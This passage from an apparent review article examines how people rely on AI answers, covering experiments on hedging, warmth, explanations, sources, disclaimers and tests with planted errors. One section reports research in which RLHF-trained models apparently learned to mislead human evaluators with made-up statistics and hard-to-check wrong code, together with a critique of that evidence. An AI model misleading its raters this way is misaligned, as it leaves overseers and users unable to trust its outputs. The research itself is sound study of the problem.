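The friendly and hedged versions each move both rates by ten points in the same direction. People have lowered or raised their acceptance threshold, but they tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, with d′ between 0.51 and 0.59 in the first three rows. With evidence, they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is the pattern expected from better judgement, and d′ rises to 0.93. If both rates rise by different amounts, the result is harder to interpret, and d′ is a safer guide than percentage points, especially when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

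Final accuracy can hide the difference:

change in accuracy = share of answers that are right × change in right answers accepted − share that are wrong × change in wrong answers accepted

When half the answers are wrong, accuracy stays the same if people's acceptance of right and wrong answers rises equally. Many experiments use that mix, so their accuracy figures don't show whether people became more or less willing to accept answers overall. When 90% of the answers are right, the friendly version gives the highest accuracy in the table, although it didn't help people tell which answers to doubt. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that researchers distinguish reliance from decision quality when they assess features such as explanations.

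### Reliance on the opening words

Hiding the answer is one way to isolate the effect of wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *REL-A.I*, in nine studies with 450 participants. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes the procedure and three experiments with 50 people each.

Participants play a trivia game with several AI agents. They see a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…". They then either rely on the agent or say they will look the answer up later. Relying earns points if the agent is right and loses points if it is wrong, while choosing to look the answer up scores zero. The points don't affect participants' pay. The reliance rate for a phrase is the share of times participants relied on an agent that used it.

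The phrases are those that nine language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, used most often to express certainty or doubt. The researchers sorted them into strong, moderate and weak statements of confidence. Each participant plays with at least two agents that differ in one respect. This lets the researchers compare the same person's behavior across agents, which matters because people disagree about how sure "likely" sounds.

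In one experiment, two agents made the same moderately confident statements, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. People relied on the moderate statements about five percentage points less often when they came from the confident agent (49% versus 54% in the text of the 2024 version, 52.4% versus 57.4% in its table). People apparently take "I'm pretty sure" as a sign of weak confidence when the agent usually says "I'm certain".

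Participants nevertheless thought better of the confident agent. They rated its competence at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the doubtful one, and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with 39.8%. They also relied on it more overall because it made so many strong statements. Based on the figures in the table, they relied on the confident agent in about 67% of questions and the doubtful one in 41%.

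Reliance also depended on the subject of the question. People relied on moderate statements in 58.5% of college mathematics questions and 49.6% of law questions, although the agents used the same phrases. The 2025 abstract reports a 10% increase for questions involving calculation. People may expect a computer to be good at arithmetic, based more on their experience with calculators than with language models.

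The best-known result is that people rely 30% more on a model that opens politely, for example with "I'm happy to help!". The 2025 abstract presents this as an effect of the greeting, which makes the model seem more competent. The 2024 version also reports a 30% difference, but between groups of participants sorted by how much more competent the greeting agent had seemed to them. In that version, greetings raised reliance by 1.68% on average, and the largest increase for any single greeting was 2.87%. If the published figure has the same origin, it shows that people who find an agent competent rely on it more, but it is little evidence of how a greeting affects the average user.

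### What a test of hedging against probabilities misses

Developers usually assess hedging by comparing a model's words with its probabilities. For example, a model passes if it uses "I'm pretty sure" for answers to which it assigns a 70% chance of being right, and 70% is a fair reading of the phrase. This test depends on the phrase meaning the same thing wherever it appears, which it didn't in the game. Two models with identical scores for calibrated wording could still lead people to rely on the same sentence at different rates.

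Researchers can also use the game to compare reliance with its payoff. Suppose a right answer earns as many points as a wrong one loses, and an agent's "I'm pretty sure" answers are right 70% of the time. Players should rely on all of them. Someone who relies on only half gives up half of the points they could expect to win, even though the agent's wording was perfectly calibrated. A developer could run this comparison on a new model by collecting the phrases it uses most and measuring how accurate its answers are when it uses each one.

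Because the answer is hidden, however, participants cannot notice that it looks wrong, so the reliance rate measures only their readiness to accept it. A lower rate is not in itself better or worse. Unlike most real decisions, the game also neither rewards nor penalizes people for looking something up.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed people full answers and varied both the correctness and the presentation. An earlier study by some of the same researchers (2024) tested hedges in answers to medical questions. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, people relied less on answers whose hedges contained a personal pronoun than on those with impersonal hedges. "I'm not sure" seems to reduce reliance more than a general statement that the matter is unclear.

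For the later work, Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They said they looked for explanations, sources and contradictions when deciding whether to believe a response.

The main experiment tested these features on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, choosing between two possible answers with help from an invented model called Theta. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Each person saw each format twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants received no feedback and did not know how accurate Theta was. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta and the d′ that these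 percentages imply.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. Participants also did not answer on their own first, so some of this agreement is not reliance.

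Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, so the safest reading is that explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. The participants' ratings support this. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the justification in explained answers at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A developer therefore could not learn whether users can spot wrong answers by asking them only whether an answer was well justified.

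Sources had a more useful effect. Adding them to answers without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The effect was smaller when answers already had an explanation, with agreement rising by 1.7 points for right answers and falling by 5.9 for wrong ones.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in only 37.0% of cases where they clicked, compared with 24.2% where they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a model that cites poor or invented sources could have a different effect.

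Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People still agreed with Theta in 69.7% of cases where its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% where a wrong explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so some of the gap may be due to those particular questions.

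### Explanations written to persuade

Model-written explanations could be more useful if people learned from feedback, which Kim's participants did not get. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave feedback after every decision and still found no improvement in accuracy. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also read a neutral, a somewhat persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation.

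People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The increase was less certain with the somewhat persuasive version. The extreme version seemed to produce a smaller increase, perhaps because readers found it overdone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

This result is worse than it looks because the model's predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. By the formula above, an equal rise in the acceptance of right and wrong predictions should have improved accuracy. For accuracy to stay exactly flat, acceptance of wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. The figures are too noisy to establish that ratio, but the researchers found in an exploratory analysis that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong, which is consistent with its direction.

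The share of people who did better than the model was 30.0% with no explanation and 31.2% with a neutral one, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% with persuasive ones. This difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence against persuasive explanations is weaker than the evidence that explanations in general fail to help.

### Warnings, highlighting and missing conclusions

If explanations make people too ready to agree, a designer might try to slow them down. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of doing this on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. The study used the two-step protocol, with advice from GPT-4o.

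One group saw the advice followed by a disclaimer that reminded them to verify it. A second group saw the advice with highlights on the words to which the model had given a low probability. A third read the model's reasoning without its conclusion, so they had to work out which answer it supported. The control group saw ordinary advice. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

| Version | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio of the two |
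|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The first column is the same as RAIR. The second is 1 minus the researchers' version of RSR, which is broader than Schemmer and colleagues' original because it also covers people who were wrong at first and switched to a different wrong option. Such cases must have been common, since only 36% of first answers were right. The last column is what Bo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance ratio. A value of 1 means that people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often.

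Highlighting lowered the two rates by 14 and 18 points, so it mostly made people more cautious. Leaving out the conclusion also made people less likely to follow unhelpful advice, but its effect on the ratio was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). With it, people followed more helpful advice and less unhelpful advice, as they would if their judgement had improved.

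That success is hard to explain. The disclaimer was identical on right and wrong answers, so people could not use it to decide which to doubt. They spent hardly more time on the advice than the control group, so there is little sign that it made them read more carefully. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with the control group's twelve times, across the two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and did not correct for repeated testing. One result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance, particularly with only two logic questions.

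The results from the jar task support this doubt, because none of the versions significantly improved the ratio. Advice on a numerical estimate can be wrong and still help. If someone guesses 200 for a jar of 403 chickpeas, a suggestion of 300 brings them closer, but the same suggestion would mislead someone who guessed 390. Bo and colleagues therefore defined advice as helpful or not by comparing it with the person's first guess, and counted reliance in several ways based on how far the person moved from that guess.

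When any movement towards the advice counted as reliance, leaving out the final calculation cut reliance on helpful advice from 91% to 67% and on unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. When only movements of more than halfway to the advice counted, people who had to finish the calculation followed helpful and unhelpful advice about equally often, with a ratio of 1.01 against 1.32 for the control group. That difference was not significant, but it shows that the definition of reliance can determine whether a feature looks neutral or harmful. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, people who had to finish the calculation also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did.

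Across all groups, people answering the logic questions became more confident when they followed bad advice or ignored good advice than when they chose correctly. None of the three features reliably corrected this pattern on both tasks.

### Warmth when people can check

Most people at home can open a search engine, but Bo and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, and Kim and colleagues allowed only the links that Theta provided. In the 2024 study of medical questions, participants could use a search engine, and those who did agreed less blindly with the AI system. But people with the AI system were still less accurate overall than people without it, according to the summary in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026).

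Yazan and colleagues wanted a better record of this checking than people's own reports. They asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and showed each participant a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. For about half of the participants, the chatbot answered in a neutral tone. For the others, it gave the same content with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other tool. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened during the task.

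In the records, 82 people checked all six questions on websites without AI tools, and 63 checked none. Neither the chatbot's correctness nor its warmth had a detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sites. Having search available therefore mainly helped people who already used it.

The number of ordinary sites that people visited to check answers did not predict their accuracy. Visits to other AI tools did, but mainly because people who used them were more accurate in general. The same person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more of these tools than usual, so these findings don't show that a second chatbot is a good way to check the first.

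Warmth multiplied the estimated odds that people agreed with the chatbot by 2.05 when its answer was wrong (p = 0.030) and by 1.93 when it was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues focus mostly on the wrong answers, because only that increase was statistically significant. But the two estimates are so close that they suggest warmth lowers the acceptance threshold for all answers. They give no good evidence that warmth is especially persuasive when the chatbot is wrong. Trust also increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

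These estimates also depend on an unusual choice to adjust for how confident people felt and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave those ratings after reading the warm or neutral answer, so if warmth changed the ratings, the adjustment would remove part of its effect or distort it. A simple comparison of agreement between the two groups would be easier to interpret.

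Some answers in the key were debatable. One question asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's "wrong" answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, and the key's answer was 2009, when France officially recognised it. Someone who checked carefully could have settled on either year. The extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they read, and people willing to install it may not be typical users.

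### Questions from the chatbot

Newer assistants often ask the user questions before answering, which may also change how people treat the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people choosing things such as an apartment, a car or a smart lock. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements in their instructions. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed their replies.

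People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time on the recommendation, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it broke a requirement. Their general trust in the assistant did not change.

Users were also more likely to accept an answer that broke a requirement if the assistant had asked about a related subject. For example, the smart-lock task required installation within a week, and the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. An answer that follows that preference may seem to cover installation even if it misses the deadline.

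Some extra acceptance is reasonable, because the questions made the recommendations fit people's preferences better. The experiment tested the questions and the improved fit together, as users would encounter them, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Neither is a good reason to accept a recommendation that breaks one's own requirements. Anyone following the usual advice to make assistants ask more questions may therefore also need to test whether users still read the answers.

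### When a score rewards sounding unsure

A developer who wants to reduce over-reliance can make a model hedge more. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right. With confident wording, users accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. When the model hedges every answer, these rates fall to 65% and 35%. This halves the over-reliance rate, but users also reject 28 of the right answers instead of 8.

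Users tell right answers from wrong ones about as well with the hedging as without it (d′ is 0.77 with it and 0.76 without). With the hedging, they accept 7 wrong answers instead of 14, but reject 28 right ones instead of 8. The hedging is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The ratio that Bo and colleagues use has the same problem. In this example it rises from 0.90 ÷ 0.70 = 1.29 to 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86, a bigger improvement than any of their three features achieved on the logic questions. The ratio tends to rise whenever people become stricter, because the smaller rate, in the denominator, falls by a larger proportion than the rate in the numerator. A developer who trained a model to improve either score could end up with a model that sounds doubtful about everything.

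Hedging helps more when the model reserves it for doubtful answers, as in the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues examined. Suppose the model hedges 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 20 of its 80 right ones, so that its hedging separates wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.75. If users respond to each kind of wording as before, they accept about 5 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones than with confident wording throughout. They lose about one right answer for each error avoided, compared with nearly three when the model hedges everything.

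This calculation assumes that a hedge has the same effect however often the model uses it, but in the trivia game people relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the agent usually sounded certain. So users might reject more of the 20 right answers that the model hedged than in the example. A developer who changes how often a model hedges has to measure acceptance again, separately for right and wrong answers, even if the phrases stay the same.

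## Testing whether users catch subtle errors

Most of the experiments described so far used answers that were right or wrong as a whole. But an answer can also have just one false sentence, and a reader may check nearly all the rest and still act on the error. To measure this, researchers plant small errors in answers and record which users notice them and which act on them.

### Building a pair of answers

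Suppose a tenant is deciding on 10 May whether to rent a new flat from 15 June and doesn't want to pay for two flats at once. Their current tenancy agreement asks for two months' notice. A correct answer might read: "The fixed term has ended, so you can leave whenever you like. You need to give the letting agent two months' notice in writing, and you owe rent until the notice runs out." The altered answer says "one month's notice" instead and is otherwise identical. A tenant who believes the correct answer will ask for a later start, because they owe rent on the old flat until 10 July, while one who believes the altered answer will sign for 15 June, expecting the old rent to end on 10 June.

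The two versions have the same length and tone, so if enough people read each one, a clear difference between the two groups' decisions must come from the false claim. If the answer also stated the date the notice period ends, the researcher would have to change that too. Otherwise a reader could spot the contradiction without knowing what the agreement requires.

The same method works for other kinds of error:

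| Kind of change | Correct claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number | You must give two months' notice | You must give one month's notice |
| Entity | Notice goes to the letting agent | Notice goes to the landlord |
| Date | The rent rises on 1 June | The rent rises on 1 August |
| Negation | You may not sublet the flat | You may sublet the flat |
| Cause | The damp comes from a leaking pipe | The damp comes from condensation |
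| Omitted condition | You get the deposit back if you return the keys by noon | You get the deposit back |

To test whether readers notice an omission, the researcher has to add harmless words to keep the length equal and ask whether anything is missing, since readers cannot mark a sentence that isn't there. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, warns that omissions may be especially hard to identify for this reason.

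A language model can draft the altered version, but asking the model under test to make the mistake during a live conversation may fail. Peh and colleagues instructed the model in their test to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, and it refused in all five runs. Sometimes it explained why, which would have told the candidate where the error was. They now let the model write an honest draft, then insert the errors with a program.

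Experts then need to confirm that the original is correct, that the altered claim is false and that the error would change a sensible person's decision. Without this last check, a test could include many trivial errors, such as wrong middle names or misdated footnotes, that readers reasonably ignore. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of errors planted in 623 scientific papers, addresses relevance earlier, when the errors are created. A language model first lists the paper's main claims, and a model then inserts an error that undermines one of them. This produced more than 13,000 errors, far more than experts could write by hand, but someone still needs to check that the errors are important.

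How subtle an error is depends on the readers, so the best measure is the share of a separate group who miss it under the same conditions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses an easier method, in which the model that plants each error also rates its difficulty for a general reader as low, medium or high. The rating can help sort candidate errors, but it is a prediction about readers and may be wrong.

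A separate group should read the version without the error. If 30% of readers mark the notice period as wrong when it is wrong, and 25% mark it as wrong when it is right, hardly anyone has detected the error, and most of those who marked it did so because the sentence looks suspicious.

In the main experiment, each participant should see only one version of each answer, because seeing both would reveal the change. The researcher assigns versions at random and adds a control group that makes the same decision with no answer from the model. Participants also need a way to find the error, such as a copy of the agreement. Otherwise, a missed error shows only that they lacked the information.

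### Scores for marks and for decisions

Researchers can ask participants to make a decision and then mark any claims they think are false. This gives four scores:

- **detection rate** = planted errors marked ÷ planted errors shown
- **false-alarm rate** = true claims marked as wrong ÷ true claims shown
- **loss in decision accuracy** = share of right decisions with clean answers − share with altered answers
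- **excess pass-through** = share of altered answers followed by the wrong decision that the error supports − share of the control group making that same wrong decision

Suppose 300 people decide about the new flat, in three groups of 100. Each version of the answer contains six claims.

| | No answer | Clean answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 70 | 88 | 45 |
| Sign too early | 30 | 12 | 55 |
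| Mark the notice period as wrong | – | 10 | 35 |
| True claims marked as wrong | – | 48 of 600 | 40 of 500 |

The detection rate is 35%. The false-alarm rate is 88 out of 1,100, or 8%. The loss in decision accuracy is 88 − 45 = 43 percentage points, and the excess pass-through is 55 − 30 = 25 points.

The loss is larger than the excess pass-through because it also counts the help that the altered answer failed to give. A clean answer would have raised the number of right decisions from 70 to 88, which accounts for 18 of the 43 points. The other 25 are decisions that people would have got right with no answer at all. Without the control group, a researcher might attribute all 55 early signatures to the error, although about 30 people would have signed early anyway.

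Dividing the excess by the control group's accuracy gives 25 ÷ 70, or 36%. This is the share of otherwise correct decisions that the answer made wrong, assuming it corrected no wrong ones. The ratio helps compare groups whose accuracy without help differs. With 100 people per group, the 25-point excess has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a single question gives only a rough figure.

Detecting an error is also not the same as deciding correctly. Of the 35 people who marked the error, perhaps 30 decided correctly, while the other five knew that something was wrong but guessed the wrong notice period. Another 15 might have decided correctly without marking anything, perhaps because they never planned to move so soon. A test that records only marks will not identify either group.

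### Why counting only caught errors rewards suspicion

The share of errors caught is misleading on its own, because the easiest way to catch every error is to object to every claim. Imagine two readers who each check ten answers containing 50 claims in total, five of them false. Reader G marks four of the false claims and two of the 45 true ones. Reader H marks all five false claims and 30 true ones. H catches 100% of the errors and G catches 80%, but an employer would have to recheck 35 claims to use H's work and only six to use G's.

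Peh and colleagues make this argument about tests of how well job candidates work with AI. In these tests, a hit is an error the candidate catches, and a false alarm is a true statement the candidate changes, not a wrong answer the candidate accepts. They point out that a test that scores only hits rewards candidates for being suspicious. Calculating d′ from both the hit and false-alarm rates, with the usual correction, gives 2.28 for G and 0.96 for H, which reverses their ranking by hits alone.

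Their test also places true but surprising statements beside the errors. Otherwise, a candidate could do well by marking whatever sounded odd, without checking anything. To pass such a question, a candidate must both catch the errors and leave the correct content alone. The same standard applies to actions. Cancelling an order that no rule forbids counts as a false alarm, even if caution seemed wise.

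### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest of the experiments with deliberately wrong answers. Across three experiments and a small online repeat of the first, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to puzzles with a tempting wrong solution. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

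Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Because the errors were wrong answers to whole puzzles, the experiments show how people treat a confident wrong conclusion, but not how often they miss one false detail on a page of good advice.

The table gives the main results of the first and third experiments. The columns on rejected answers cover only the puzzles on which participants opened the chatbot, a little over half of the puzzles in the first experiment.

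| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy, right AI answer | Accuracy, wrong AI answer | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Third, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% | 7.8% |

In the first experiment, people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. But having a chatbot that gave the wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 14.3 points compared with having none, because many people choose the tempting wrong answer even without help. This means people lost 31% of the answers they would have got right alone.

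Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. People were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw and 67.4% of the right ones, so they showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart.

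In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each puzzle they got right, and learned after each puzzle whether they had succeeded. They rejected 42.3% of wrong answers. The group without incentives or feedback rejected 20.0%, hardly more than the share of right answers it rejected. The first group also rejected fewer right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The percentages imply that d′, a measure of this ability, was about 1.2 with incentives and feedback and 0.3 without.

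Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce uncritical reliance but don't remove it. However, a comparison with unaided people shows no sign that they reduce the loss of accuracy from wrong AI answers. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the group without incentives (42.4% unaided, 30.7% with the AI) and by 18.7 points in the group with them (64.2% unaided, 45.5% with the AI). That is 28% and 29% of the answers that people would have got right alone. The unaided figures come from only one puzzle per person, so the larger loss in points with incentives could be due to chance.

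Both results can be true because people who tried harder solved more puzzles themselves, which helped them reject bad advice but also gave them more right answers to lose by following it. Reporting only that people rejected twice as many wrong answers would suggest that those answers had become much less harmful. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback, because the same people received both.

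### Training that made errors harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied mistakes that models made on their own, rather than deliberate errors chosen by a researcher. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters are usually short of time and miss some errors, so a model might earn better ratings by making its mistakes harder to notice.

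The team trained small models, which are now old, on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage and the model's argument for one answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

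The main score was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. It is 1 minus the detection rate. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
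| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but the share of their answers that evaluators approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. Combined with the published error rates, these figures imply that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before.

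The evaluators' comments suggest why they missed more errors. In one reading question, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the trained model passed every test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended on testing.

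Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The program that scored the answers during training was never given the passages. The model could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. In the programming task, the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

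They then repeated one of the three training runs with a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. Wen's team had told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often lack the full text too. The published paper does not mention the cuts.

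Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so its results on how people judged those particular models still stand. But the original experiment is no longer convincing evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes errors harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists and consider the risk plausible.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support using a different measure. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the highest satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and selectively true statements all became more common in a test about shopping advice. Ratings and honesty can therefore move in opposite directions, though the result does not show whether readers who looked for the misleading statements would have found them.

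### The same errors in chat and in an encyclopedia

Whether people notice an error may also depend on where they read it. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) wrote short answers to general questions, such as how many bones the human body has, and made an altered version of each with two to four errors. Some errors were factual, and others were contradictions that a reader could spot without knowing the subject. For example, the altered answer about meeting a wolf correctly recommended making loud noises but said the purpose was to avoid being noticed.

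In two experiments, 1,222 participants received the same words in one of three forms: an encyclopedia page, a recording of a chatbot typing its answer, or a voice assistant reading aloud. They rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. The score was the difference between their ratings of clean and altered answers, so a higher score means people distinguished the two better.

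In both experiments, people distinguished clean from altered answers better when they read the encyclopedia than when they listened to the voice assistant. The encyclopedia's advantage over the chatbot was significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.212 in the first, p = 0.029 in the second). The abstract's claim that people detected inaccuracies better in static text than in either conversational form is therefore better supported for voice than for chat.

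Participants considered online encyclopedias the most trustworthy source in general, but on average they rated the answers from the conversational sources as more credible. Removing the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa in half of the second experiment made no detectable difference. A source's reputation for unreliability evidently did little to make people doubt a particular answer.

These ratings measure detection only indirectly. Someone who gives the altered wolf answer a low score may have noticed the contradiction, or may have disliked the correct advice about noise. Asking participants to mark the false sentence would have shown whether they noticed it. Participants also watched recordings, so they could not ask the chatbot for an explanation, which might have exposed some of the errors.

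A later experiment found a clearer difference between chat and ordinary text. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people two true and two false health texts as articles, ChatGPT replies or forum posts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were as follows:

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
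|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT reply | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format hardly affected ratings of true texts, but the chatbot version raised ratings of false ones, so its readers were worse at telling true from false, not just more trusting. However, the false texts made wholly false claims, such as that urine has healing powers, rather than changing one detail in a sound answer. Readers did even worse with the forum version, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI. The formats also differed in more than whether they were conversational, since the article had a photograph, for instance, and the forum post came from a user whose name hinted at medical expertise.

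### Planting errors in longer texts

The texts in these experiments are short, so readers have few places to look for an error. In a report of several pages, a person may run out of time or patience before reaching it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the material grew denser, the evaluators relied more on how well an answer was written and accepted more well-formed wrong answers. The criteria and scoring forms also changed between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

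Researchers have built large collections of longer texts with planted errors, mainly to test programs. *FLAWS* plants errors in whole scientific papers, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does so by adding contradictions, to test automatic peer review. Researchers could also use these texts to test people if they added an error-free version of each text, a decision for the reader to make and a control group that doesn't see the text. For example, readers could decide whether a paper's results justify a change in treatment.

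At the same false-alarm rate, longer answers produce more false alarms. In a 100-claim report with one error, a reader with the 8% rate from the tenancy example would mark about eight true claims as wrong, and would have to check each of them to find the real error. The detection rate doesn't measure that work, so researchers should also record how long people spend checking and state how much harm a wrong decision would do.

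### How laboratory errors differ from real ones

People who know that an answer may contain an error read it differently from people who simply want help. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues only had to judge answers. Participants in Anderl's experiments rated accuracy after every answer, so by the second one they knew the researchers were interested in accuracy. Detection rates are probably higher in such studies than in everyday use.

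Researchers can collect all the decisions first and ask participants to mark errors only at the end, so that participants make each decision without having been told to look for errors. However, participants may forget what they noticed earlier. Researchers can also warn a random half of the participants about errors and measure how much the warning changes the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Peh and colleagues plant errors in only one type of question, because if every question contained one, every score would partly measure how well participants check for errors.

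Planted errors may also be easier to spot because they fit badly with the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation*, raters examined 50 of the planted contradictions and judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reader might notice that a sentence doesn't fit without understanding what is false, which would inflate the detection rate.

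But natural errors can leave clues of their own. A model that lacks the information to answer correctly may contradict itself or give weak reasons, as some of the wrong explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Wen and colleagues describe an answer from their untrained model that began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. A planted error sits in an otherwise sound answer, so it may lack such clues and be harder to catch. The bias could go in either direction. To find out which, a researcher could collect some of the model's real errors, have experts pair each with a corrected version, and compare detection rates for the two kinds of error.

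The share of altered answers also matters. Half of the chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were wrong, far more than users of a good current model would expect on ordinary questions. A high error rate makes people more careful only if they notice it, and participants without feedback gave little sign of noticing. With feedback, participants rejected many more wrong answers, but they may have done so partly because they learned that this chatbot was often wrong. The same feedback on a model that was wrong once in 50 answers might teach people to stop checking.

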